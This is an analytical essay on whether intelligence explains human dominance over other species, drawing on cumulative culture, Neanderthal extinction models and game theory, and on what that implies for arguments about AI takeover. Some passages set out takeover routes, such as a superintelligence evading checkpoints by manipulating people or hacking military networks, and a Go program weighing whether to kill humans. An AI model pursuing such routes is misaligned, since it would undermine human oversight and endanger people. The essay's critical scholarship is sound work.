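| People live almost as far south as the tip of South America | 13,000 |
| Farming begins | 12,000 |
| Writing begins | 5,000 |
| The Industrial Revolution begins | 250 |

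Farming has existed for only the last 4% of the time since human brains reached modern size, and industry for less than 0.1%. Brains have not grown since farming began, so brain growth cannot explain why human power has increased so much since then.

A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who goes further and says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. This is too strong for at least the last 45,000 years. People had crossed the sea to Australia by the start of that period, which only one other land mammal, a rodent, had done. Hunters also probably helped cause the Ice Age extinctions, long before anyone farmed. Some important changes in the brain may also not show up in its volume, since human skulls kept getting rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, but that change also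 ended long before the first cities.

### Stranded explorers

The main alternative to raw intelligence as an explanation for human dominance is cumulative culture, knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. People alone in the wild are almost helpless, and Henrich (2018), in *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that humans dominate the planet because of their "collective brains", the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes the popular view that Henrich opposes, in which people survive in unfamiliar places because they are clever enough to invent the tools they need.

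European explorers tested that view by accident. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had lived for at least 700 years, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the local Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

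Boyd and colleagues describe how much a hunter had to learn to catch a seal in winter. He had to find the seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that it was still in use, and feel the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole, tied a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon with a detachable head, waterproof boots, and a soapstone lamp that burned seal fat through a wick of moss. No one person had discovered all of these techniques and tools.

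Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test of intelligence because its crew of 129 needed far more food in one place than a small Inuit camp did, and lead from their tinned food may have poisoned them. Chimpanzees in their place would presumably have died sooner. The disaster shows that human intelligence is not enough to survive there without local knowledge, but it leaves open whether less intelligent animals could have built up that knowledge.

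### How groups gain and lose knowledge

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because the same people had certain tools, lost them and regained them. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, so they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in nearby streams. They remembered that these tools existed but could not work out how to make them.

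Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. The Polar Inuit population, which had been shrinking, then grew, although their intelligence had presumably stayed the same.

Copying alone does not produce this kind of knowledge, as Boyd and colleagues explain with a simple evolutionary argument. Working something out takes effort, so an animal that copies does better than its neighbours while most of them work things out for themselves, and copying spreads. But soon copiers are copying other copiers, and fewer animals check whether the behaviour still suits the conditions. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than animals that learn alone, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

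Copying helps the whole group if individuals copy selectively and add something. People can solve the easy problems themselves and copy others on the hard ones. They can also start from the best existing design, since altering a good bow is much easier than inventing one. And they can copy whoever is most successful without knowing why that person succeeds, because someone who copies a good archer's bow in every detail will copy the one feature that matters along with several that don't.

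The keel of the West Greenland kayak developed in this way. Hunters could not aim a gun from a kayak before it veered off course. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work, and then fixed a half-submerged board to the stern, like a ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, embarrassed by their crude versions, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Over the next fifty years, other people's small improvements produced the modern keel.

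A larger group has more people who might stumble on an improvement. Henrich set out the mathematics in 2004, in a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners end up less skilled than that person, but a few end up better, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average level of skill changes by

change per generation = −(usual copying loss) + (spread among learners) × (0.58 + ln N),

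where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The group keeps a skill only if the change is not negative. The table gives the smallest group that can do so, with the copying loss measured in multiples of the spread. A high loss represents a skill that is hard to copy.

| Usual copying loss | Smallest group that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

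A group that fell from 200 people to 60 would keep the easiest of these skills but gradually lose a skill with a copying loss of 5. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where tools became simpler after the sea cut the island off from mainland Australia.

The evidence from other societies is mixed. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments and archaeological studies that link larger groups to richer culture, but also a finding that population size and the number of tool types do not correlate among recent hunter-gatherers. Wakano and colleagues reply that better tools also allow a population to grow, so groups should settle into one of two stable states, large with advanced tools or small with simple ones. If all the hunter-gatherers in the sample were near the same state, no correlation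 would appear. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

### The abilities that culture requires

Other apes also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have not developed anything like kayaks. A defender of premise 2 can argue that human individuals must therefore have something that other apes lack. Henrich's own formula supports this, because if better learners reduced the copying loss from 9 to 5, a skill that once needed a population of 4,550 to survive would need only 83. A moderate improvement in individual ability would help as much as making the population 55 times larger. Fogarty (2017) also argues that population size and cognitive capacity together shape how complex a culture becomes.

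Faithful imitation may be one of the crucial abilities. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box containing food and includes some plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly leave out the useless ones and so get the food more efficiently.

The chimpanzees' method would be dangerous with a food such as bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, even though it looks more intelligent. People make manioc edible by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time. A cook who skipped a step because the root already tasted fine could slowly poison the family.

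Researchers disagree about which ability matters most. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* lists faithful copying, understanding other minds and sharing goals among the candidates, but notes that some researchers doubt whether cumulative culture needs faithful copying. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker emphasises reasoning, which allows people to make weapons and traps that defeat the fixed defences of plants and animals. He adds in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* (2013) that language lets people share what they know about cause and effect. On his account, intelligence, social life and language evolved together.

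Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain human success. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives individual intelligence a key role in inventing and choosing between practices, but argues that many people of modest intelligence working over generations can achieve far more than a single genius.

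*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that the hunter-gatherer way of life, with its mobile bands and ties between camps, favoured the evolution of teaching and accurate copying. If so, humans' unusual form of society helped to produce their unusual minds.

Learning from others is a cognitive ability, so the cultural account still relies on intelligence to explain human dominance. But it changes which abilities matter and makes their effect depend on population size and time. Premise 2 is plausible if it means that humans needed unusual minds to gain control, but much less plausible if it means that such minds were enough.

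### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a useful test because they had large brains and still disappeared. They had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago. According to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), they were gone within about 5,000 years, and their brains were essentially the same size as ours. Equal size does not prove equal ability, and some researchers think Neanderthal brains were organised differently.

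Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether culture could have decided the outcome between equally intelligent species. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model competition. For each species,

growth per head = r × [1 − (own numbers + b × rival numbers) ÷ carrying capacity].

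Here r is how fast the species' population grows when it has plenty of room, and b is how much of the species' resources one rival uses, compared with one of the species' own members. The carrying capacity is the population the land can support. In the model, a more advanced culture raises the carrying capacity, and a larger population develops a more advanced culture.

Suppose, with invented numbers, a valley can feed 100 Neanderthals using their tools or 400 modern humans using theirs, and b is 0.5 for both. Twenty modern humans arrive when the valley already holds 100 Neanderthals.

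| Species | Own numbers + b × rival numbers | Carrying capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 | 100 | They decline |
| Modern humans | 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 | 400 | They grow |

In a model by Gilpin and colleagues, modern humans start with a fifth as many people as the Neanderthals and no advantage in intelligence. Once there are more than 200 modern humans, they use up everything the Neanderthals need, and the Neanderthals die out. This outcome is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes. One likely reason is that a small group can then become numerous before it loses its skills or its rivals catch up.

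In the same model, modern humans could win because they were better learners. The model therefore shows that a cultural difference could have been enough, but it doesn't rule out a role for intelligence, despite what the phrase "not smarts" in the Stanford headline might suggest.

Other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without assuming that modern humans had any advantage. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that the Neanderthals were so few that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random runs of deaths could have wiped them out even without competition from modern humans. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assumed that chance alone determined which species took over an area. Modern humans could replace their losses because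 more kept arriving from Africa, while the Neanderthals could not. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* suggests that repeated small migrations of modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding.

Recent genetic work weakens the case that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, at least in one region. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, describes DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The DNA shows almost no mating between close relatives, including first cousins. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports that harmful mutations were not significantly more common in late Neanderthals than in earlier ones. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces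 most late European Neanderthals to a single expansion from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, so the species still had little genetic diversity.

Several simulations suggest that modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that only competition, not abrupt climate change or interbreeding, could reproduce the speed of the decline. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a study in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming modern humans became numerous. Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, reports that a University of Cantabria study attributes the extinction to the spread of modern humans together with the Neanderthals' social isolation. Isolation would matter in Henrich's model too,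 because small, separate groups struggle to keep complex skills.

In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 researchers to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each factor had contributed to the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 |
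| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.19 |

The researchers agreed most about population size and were deeply divided over cognitive advantages. The survey predates the genetic results from Belgium and France, so the rating for inbreeding might be lower today. Wakano and colleagues note that modern humans were probably more numerous than Neanderthals, but that nobody has a compelling account of why. If there were fewer Neanderthals because they were less inventive, a cognitive difference would explain the factor that the researchers rated highest.

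Nobody yet knows whether the more intelligent species won. But the models show that one human species could have replaced another without being more intelligent, which is a reason not to infer greater intelligence from the replacement alone.

### Dominance before intelligence

In 1990 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed that human ancestors first became ecologically dominant and that this dominance then made them more intelligent. The anthropologists Mark Flinn and Carol Ward and the psychologist David Geary developed the idea in 2005. They use "ecological dominance" to mean that predators, hunger and bad weather had come to have less effect on a person's chances of surviving and having children than other people did.

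Tools, fire and group hunting could have made humans dominant over other species. The main obstacle to leaving descendants was then other humans, who often competed in coalitions. People who could keep allies and predict their rivals' plans did better, and their children inherited some of that ability, so the next generation faced cleverer rivals. Once a brain is good enough to find food, further growth may help little with that task, but it keeps helping people outwit rivals whose brains are growing too.

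This would explain why human brains kept growing despite the energy they use, and why people can do things, such as higher mathematics, that no hunter-gatherer needed for finding food. It would also mean that human intelligence and human dominance are correlated partly because dominance led to greater intelligence. The present gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees would then be larger than the gap humans needed to become dominant.

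One difficulty is explaining how human ancestors became dominant in the first place. If making weapons and controlling fire required unusual intelligence, then intelligence came before dominance. Supporters can answer that the two rose together, with each small gain in ability bringing slightly more dominance and competition. Such a loop is hard to test with fossils. Brains were already growing about two million years ago, when big cats still hunted hominins, while the earliest good evidence of fire use is only about a million years old.

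A 2018 model by Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner also counts against Alexander's hypothesis, because it gives competition a much smaller role than he did. The model calculated which mixture of challenges would produce a brain and body of human size, given how much energy brain tissue uses. The best match was about 60% environmental challenges, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups, with almost no role for competition between individuals. This result depends on assumptions about how skill affects the amount of food obtained, so it is not conclusive.

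### A genius in the Stone Age

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, applies the cultural account to the takeover argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary present-day American. Alice could spend a whole day fetching water, whereas Bob can order drinks made on other continents. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from living among people who coordinate through banks, markets and the internet.

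An AI system that was only as intelligent as a person would therefore not have humanity's power. Even one twice as intelligent as anyone alive would not have technology twice as good, because a single person adds almost nothing to the technology that everyone uses. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

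This is a good objection to the idea that a system slightly more intelligent than a person could quickly overpower everyone. As Grace accepts, it is weaker when many systems work together, since they could form something like a society of their own.

Unlike Alice, language models start by learning from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the knowledge already available to them on the internet a "culture overhang", and suggests that the same program and computing power might have achieved little in 1950, without the internet to learn from. If human power comes from culture, machines that can absorb culture have access to the same source of power. They can also share what they learn faster than people can, because copying a trained system takes far less time than training a human expert.

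Grace agrees with much of this. Her best guess is that AI systems will absorb humanity's knowledge and coordinate better than people do, which would put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument from individual intelligence suggests. But she points out that people also learn from customs, from working beside others and from objects such as factories, which contain knowledge that nobody has written down. Franklin's men had an extensive library but starved because they lacked skills that the Inuit taught in person.

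Grace adds that a person's power depends on what society allows. People can own property, vote, hold office and sign contracts, and they may refuse to let AI systems do the same. If an AI system's owners collect the income from its work, the system may gain little power even when the work is excellent.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises a different doubt. Chimpanzees accumulate almost no knowledge compared with humans, but humans and AI systems would both accumulate a great deal, so the gap between them might matter less. A machine that reads everything people have written learns what people already know. AI systems would gain a lasting advantage from culture only if they used that knowledge better than people do, or made discoveries that people could not quickly learn from them.

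## Three ways to read the claim that intelligence wins control

Premise 2 of the takeover argument explains why humans control other species. Premise 3 generalizes this into the rule that a large advantage in intelligence brings control. People state the rule in similar ways, but their versions imply different things about how much intelligence control requires. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts opposing arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one chain, used by four speakers, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it. That claim depends on how wide the gap is. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it plausible that a "sufficiently intelligent" system could dominate humanity if it wanted to, which suggests that the system has to reach a certain level of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Second species argument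 for AI x-risk* gives a bolder version, in which humans lose control of the future once another "species" has cognitive abilities superior to theirs, so any superiority seems to be enough.

### A law, a tendency or a threshold

The table sets out three readings of premise 3 and compares each with the evidence from animals.

| Reading | Claim | Prediction about animals | What biologists have found |
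|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The more intelligent side wins | Cleverer species nearly always control or displace the less clever species they compete with | Body mass decides most fights between birds, and a snake wiped out the crows of Guam |
| Tendency | Intelligence helps, other things being equal | Among otherwise similar species, the cleverer ones do somewhat better on average | This is mostly true of settling in new places, but the results on extinction are mixed and few studies have tested direct contests |
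| Threshold view | Intelligence brings control only past some divide | Below the divide, extra cleverness gives no species control | No species except humans decides the fate of others on purpose |

The tendency view fits the evidence well but gives the takeover argument little support. A bird that is somewhat more likely to settle on a new island has an advantage, but more numerous or heavier opponents, or a disease, can easily outweigh it. The takeover argument needs something closer to the law or the threshold view.

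The threshold view also fits, but the fit is weak evidence for it, because the view predicts that intelligence makes little difference to control among animals, except in one species. The view also needs an account of what the threshold is. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggest passing on knowledge, making better weapons than other animals have, or building shelters and storing food. The commenter who proposes weapons adds that human-level intelligence would not be worth the drawbacks of a big brain if animals had much stronger natural weapons and there were no metal for guns. If so, the threshold depends on the surroundings as well as on the mind.

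The threshold view supports the takeover argument only if there is also a second divide somewhere above humans. Vinding doubts that there is one of comparable importance. Humans went from no symbolic language to advanced language, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Vinding thinks nobody can repeat these steps from zero to one. A machine could refine biology, for example, but it could not take biology from no theory of evolution to a good one, because people have already done that. This is a strong reason to doubt that the same step could happen again, but a weaker reason to doubt that other steps exist, because we may be unable to foresee them, just as a chimpanzee could not have foreseen science.

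### Ten invented encounters

Three hypotheses could explain human dominance. The first, the law, is that the cleverer side generally wins. The second, the threshold view, is that humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not. The third, accident, is that humans were lucky, perhaps because climate or geography happened to set off a runaway growth of culture in one species. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how much the animal record should change the mind of someone who starts out believing the law.

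Suppose that researchers find ten independent encounters between a cleverer and a less clever animal species, and that the cleverer one comes out ahead in six. All the numbers here are invented. The law predicts that the cleverer species wins each encounter with a probability of 90%. Accident makes each encounter a coin toss, and the threshold view allows a slight advantage, 55%. Then, for each hypothesis,

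final probability = (starting probability × chance of the result) ÷ (sum of the same product for all three).

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of exactly six wins in ten | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Threshold view | 25% | 23.8% | 51% |
| Accident | 25% | 20.5% | 44% |

Someone who gave the law a 50% chance at first should lower that to about 5%. The threshold view and the accident view started out equally likely and remain almost equally likely, because they predict nearly the same thing about animals other than humans.

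The result depends on how strict the law is. If the law predicted a win only 70% of the time, the chance of six wins in ten would be 20%, and the law's probability would barely fall, from 50% to 47%. But a law with that many exceptions is a tendency, and it doesn't imply that the more intelligent side gains control. For real encounters, the shift should be smaller and less certain than calculated here, because related species are not independent cases and nobody seems to have compiled a list of contests scored by the intelligence of each side.

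Choosing between the threshold view and the accident view requires looking at humans. Humans dominate other species and also have the most capable minds, which would be a coincidence if intelligence had nothing to do with dominance. This favours the threshold view, though less strongly if Alexander was right that dominance came first and then made humans more intelligent.

### Extinctions without a contest

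Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) attack the law directly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They deny that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones, and describe relations between species as a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom. Their main counterexample is the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They write that one species destroys another by competing for the same resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering the climate or habitat it depends on. They argue that AI does none of these things at present.

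Although the plants are a good counterexample to a law about extinction, they are a poor one to a law about control, because they changed the air without deciding which animals would survive. Richards and colleagues also go too far when they say they know of no species, apart from humans, that drove a less intelligent one extinct. Cats and rats that people brought to islands have wiped out many native bird and reptile species, at least some of which were less intelligent than cats.

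Defenders of the takeover argument can accept nearly all of this history. They answer that strength or venom easily outweighs a small gap in intelligence, but not a very large one. A species several times as clever as a rhinoceros might still be unable to threaten rhinos. Humans, whose lead is much larger, have brought rhinos close to extinction without malice, mainly because some people wanted their horns.

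This is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to say what "large" means. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, while an elephant's brain weighs millions of times as much as a moth's. But as AI Impacts observes, it isn't clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. Elephants and moths compete over very little, so the elephants have not lost a contest. Still, the comparison shows that a wide gap, at least in brain tissue, is not enough for dominance. A defender has to add that the more intelligent side must have a particular ability the other lacks, such as planning or language, which turns the answer into a version of the threshold view.

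### Beyond the range of animals

Animal data cannot reveal much about abilities far outside the range of animals. Wang and Liu's line for introduced birds gives success rates above 100% for extremely inventive species, so it must bend somewhere. A graph of control against intelligence could also bend. The animal record fits a curve that rises gently and flattens out, but it also fits one that stays near zero across the whole range of animals and then climbs steeply.

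Vinding questions whether the range of intelligence above humans is as large as people assume. On one popular scale, a chimpanzee scores 60, an average human 98 and Einstein 100, and future AI might score hundreds of points more. Vinding compares this scale with the Elo system in chess, which rates players by their results.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
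| Expert | 2000–2199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human | 2882 |
| Best possible player (estimate) | about 3600 |

In chess, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers took about four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, and by then they had roughly a million times more computing power. This is good evidence that human ability covers a wide range in at least one skill, though Vinding accepts that chess does not represent every task.

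It is less reassuring about who would win. In the Elo system,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(opponent's lead ÷ 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Against an opponent 718 points stronger, Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in a hundred games. A gap can be small compared with the range of human ability and still decide almost every game.

### When the definition settles the question

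Some of this disagreement is over the definition of "intelligence". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define it as the work of predicting and steering the world. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this builds the conclusion into the definition, because anything that steers the world well is already getting its way. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that the two abilities blend, since good predictions sometimes require experiments. The review replies that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still could not control the weather.

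The review is right that prediction and steering are separate abilities. But its claim that language models only predict is out of date, because they now carry out long tasks as agents.

Russell's definition, the ability to achieve one's objectives, raises the same problem. If survival counts as an objective, the brown tree snake was more intelligent than the Mariana crow, because on Guam the snake survived and the crow did not. Premise 3 would then be true whichever species survived. Defining intelligence as the ability to learn and solve problems makes the premise testable, because researchers can measure that ability before the animals meet.

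Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), define intelligence more carefully, as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". By this definition, one victory on one island is little evidence of intelligence. But if many of the environments that count contain capable opponents who resist, any agent with a high enough score beats capable opponents by definition, and premise 3 is again almost empty.

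Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also rely on a definition when they answer the Noema essay in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Richards and colleagues had argued that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a machine could threaten it, such as automating the whole economy or giving AI systems control of weapons. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past the checkpoints that come after its creation by making money on financial markets, manipulating people or hacking into military networks. They infer this from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which would include planning and persuasion.

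This reasoning isn't circular, because we can measure skill at persuasion without assuming that the persuader ends up in control. But a machine could be far more persuasive than any person and still fail to persuade the particular people guarding its power supply. Its success would also depend on the guards and the safeguards, so we can't settle the question by defining superintelligence.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) avoids the problem by separating three sources of an agent's impact: discoveries it makes through intelligence, know-how it already has, and direct control. The Polar Inuit, for example, regained their kayaks through know-how, with no change in intelligence. In Luuk's model, a more intelligent agent can speed up a task by at most the ratio of its intelligence to the other agent's, however hard the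 task is. Compulsory approvals reduce the advantage further. Suppose a person needs 90 days of trial and error and 10 days of waiting for permission, and a machine does the trial and error ten times as fast. The machine needs 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it finishes about five times as fast as the person. If permission takes 90 days, the machine finishes less than twice as fast.

These results come from a model, and the three sources are not independent, since an agent can use its intelligence to acquire know-how and control. Still, separating them makes premise 3 testable, because it allows for an agent that is very intelligent but has little power.

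### Foot soldiers, generals and Go programs

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for catastrophe equivocates, using one word in two senses. The argument's first claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only goal.

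Müller and Cannon think both claims are true, but for different senses of "intelligence". A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. This is like human intelligence but greater, and it includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a fixed goal. If they are right, the two claims do not combine into a valid argument.

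Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. A general has to notice when the problem itself has changed, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program resembles the soldier, since it can play superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board. It would become dangerous only if it could reason about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program that considers killing all humans to improve its chances of winning, and ask why a system capable of that thought could not also conclude that some things matter more than Go.

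Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. The Go program could consider whether killing people is bad, but its only standard for "bad" is the number of games it wins. By that standard, killing everyone has zero utility if it doesn't lose the program any games. The program could also consider adopting a different goal, but it would judge the change by its effect on games won, so it would nearly always keep its current goal. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and Häggström suggests that it might likewise reject our moral beliefs because they are false by its own standard.

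Häggström concedes that the reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström is sceptical. Unless all three are true, the reply seems to succeed, because an agent can be excellent at working out consequences without sharing human views about which consequences matter.

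The exchange mostly concerns what a powerful machine would want, but the point about stepping outside the game also bears on premise 3. If superhuman skill within a fixed game brings no control, control requires an ability to look beyond the game. Biologists have rarely tested animals for this ability. Puzzle boxes, colour-learning tasks and transparent tubes are all fixed games designed by an experimenter. The usual scores may therefore fail to measure the ability that matters most, even on the problem-solving definition, which makes premise 3 testable.

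### How a less clever player can win

The structure of a contest can cancel the advantage of a clearly more intelligent side. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that people who expect the cleverer side to win often compare the situation to chess or Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas in most real conflicts both sides can lose.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk–Dove game in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle disputes without serious violence, as when a stag yields to a rival. Suppose two animals want food worth 4 points. A Hawk always fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser's injury takes away 10 points, so each Hawk gets (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3 on average. The first number in each cell of the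 table is animal A's payoff and the second is animal B's.

| | B fights (Hawk) | B yields (Dove) |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights (Hawk)** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **A yields (Dove)** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Fighting does better than yielding when most rivals yield, and worse when most rivals fight. If h is the share of Hawks in the population, a Hawk gets −3h + 4(1 − h) on average and a Dove gets 2(1 − h). These are equal when h is 0.4, so the population settles at 40% Hawks and 60% Doves. The animals don't have to work this out, because whichever type is doing better leaves more offspring.

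The same table describes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. "Fight" now means driving straight. (A real crash would be far worse than −3, but the reasoning is the same.) Suppose driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where driver B can see. A can no longer swerve, so B must choose between −3 for driving straight and 0 for swerving. B swerves, and A gets 4.

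A did not need to be smarter than B, and the trick worked because B was rational enough to find the best response. During the Cold War, people used similar reasoning to argue for automatic retaliation against a nuclear attack. A country that has already suffered a first strike gains nothing by striking back, so its threat to retaliate is more believable if no human can call off the strike.

A more intelligent player could respond by committing first, by making sure it never sees the other side's commitment, or by becoming known for never giving in to threats, so that nobody gains by making them. Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor offers to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips if the captive adopts its goal, and threatens to smash the captive and destroy paperclips if it refuses. According to the two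 classical theories of rational choice, the captive should give in. A newer and more controversial theory, functional decision theory, is partly an attempt to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

Conflicts between countries often resemble Hawk–Dove more than chess. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. One reason is that ruling people who resist is sometimes not worth the effort. But the people on both sides were about equally intelligent, so these conflicts show the limits of power and provide little evidence about the effects of a large gap in intelligence.

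Commitment helps the weaker side only if a fight would seriously hurt the stronger one. A gorilla that stood its ground against a logging company would be fully committed, but the company would lose almost nothing by continuing to cut down the forest.

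## How AI systems differ from competing animals

People design AI systems, test them and decide how many there will be, none of which gorillas did with the first humans. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it as something like a separate species. People who make the takeover argument do this when they compare AI's relationship to humans with humans' relationship to gorillas.

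Premise 4 is that AI systems will have a large advantage in intelligence over humans, and the conclusion is that they could use it to take control. Evidence about animals cannot settle either claim, because AI systems differ from animals in ways that affect both.

| | Competing animals | AI systems | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Young take months or years to grow up | A copy is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it | AI |
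| Knowledge | Each animal learns most things for itself | Every copy starts with what the original learned | AI |
| Speed | Nerve cells set the pace | Better hardware can raise the pace | AI |
| Upkeep | Most animals find their own food | People run the chips and power stations | Humans |
| Origin | No species designs its rivals | People design, select and test the systems | Humans |
| Spread | Animals travel by themselves or with people | People install the systems themselves | Unclear |

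### Copying and speed

Large brains tend to slow an animal's breeding, but an AI system has no childhood. The main limit on its numbers is hardware:

number of copies = (computing power available) ÷ (computing power each copy needs).

Suppose a data centre can run 100,000 copies of a system, each working at the speed of one person. If a better system needs four times as much computing power per copy, the same data centre can run only 25,000 copies. Greater ability still takes more resources, as it does in animals, but the owner can add them by buying more chips, without waiting for offspring to mature.

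Grace argues that the chance of a takeover depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. If all of them together are slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably cannot take over the world. If they match a million human civilisations, they probably can. But only thinking aimed at gaining power would count towards a takeover:

effort aimed at power = (total AI effort) × (share serving goals nobody intended) × (share of that spent on gaining power).

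Multiplying 100,000 copies by invented shares of 1% and 10% gives the equivalent of 100 people. That average could mislead, because copies of one system share its flaws. The 1% share might mean a 1% chance that all 100,000 copies pursue a goal nobody intended.

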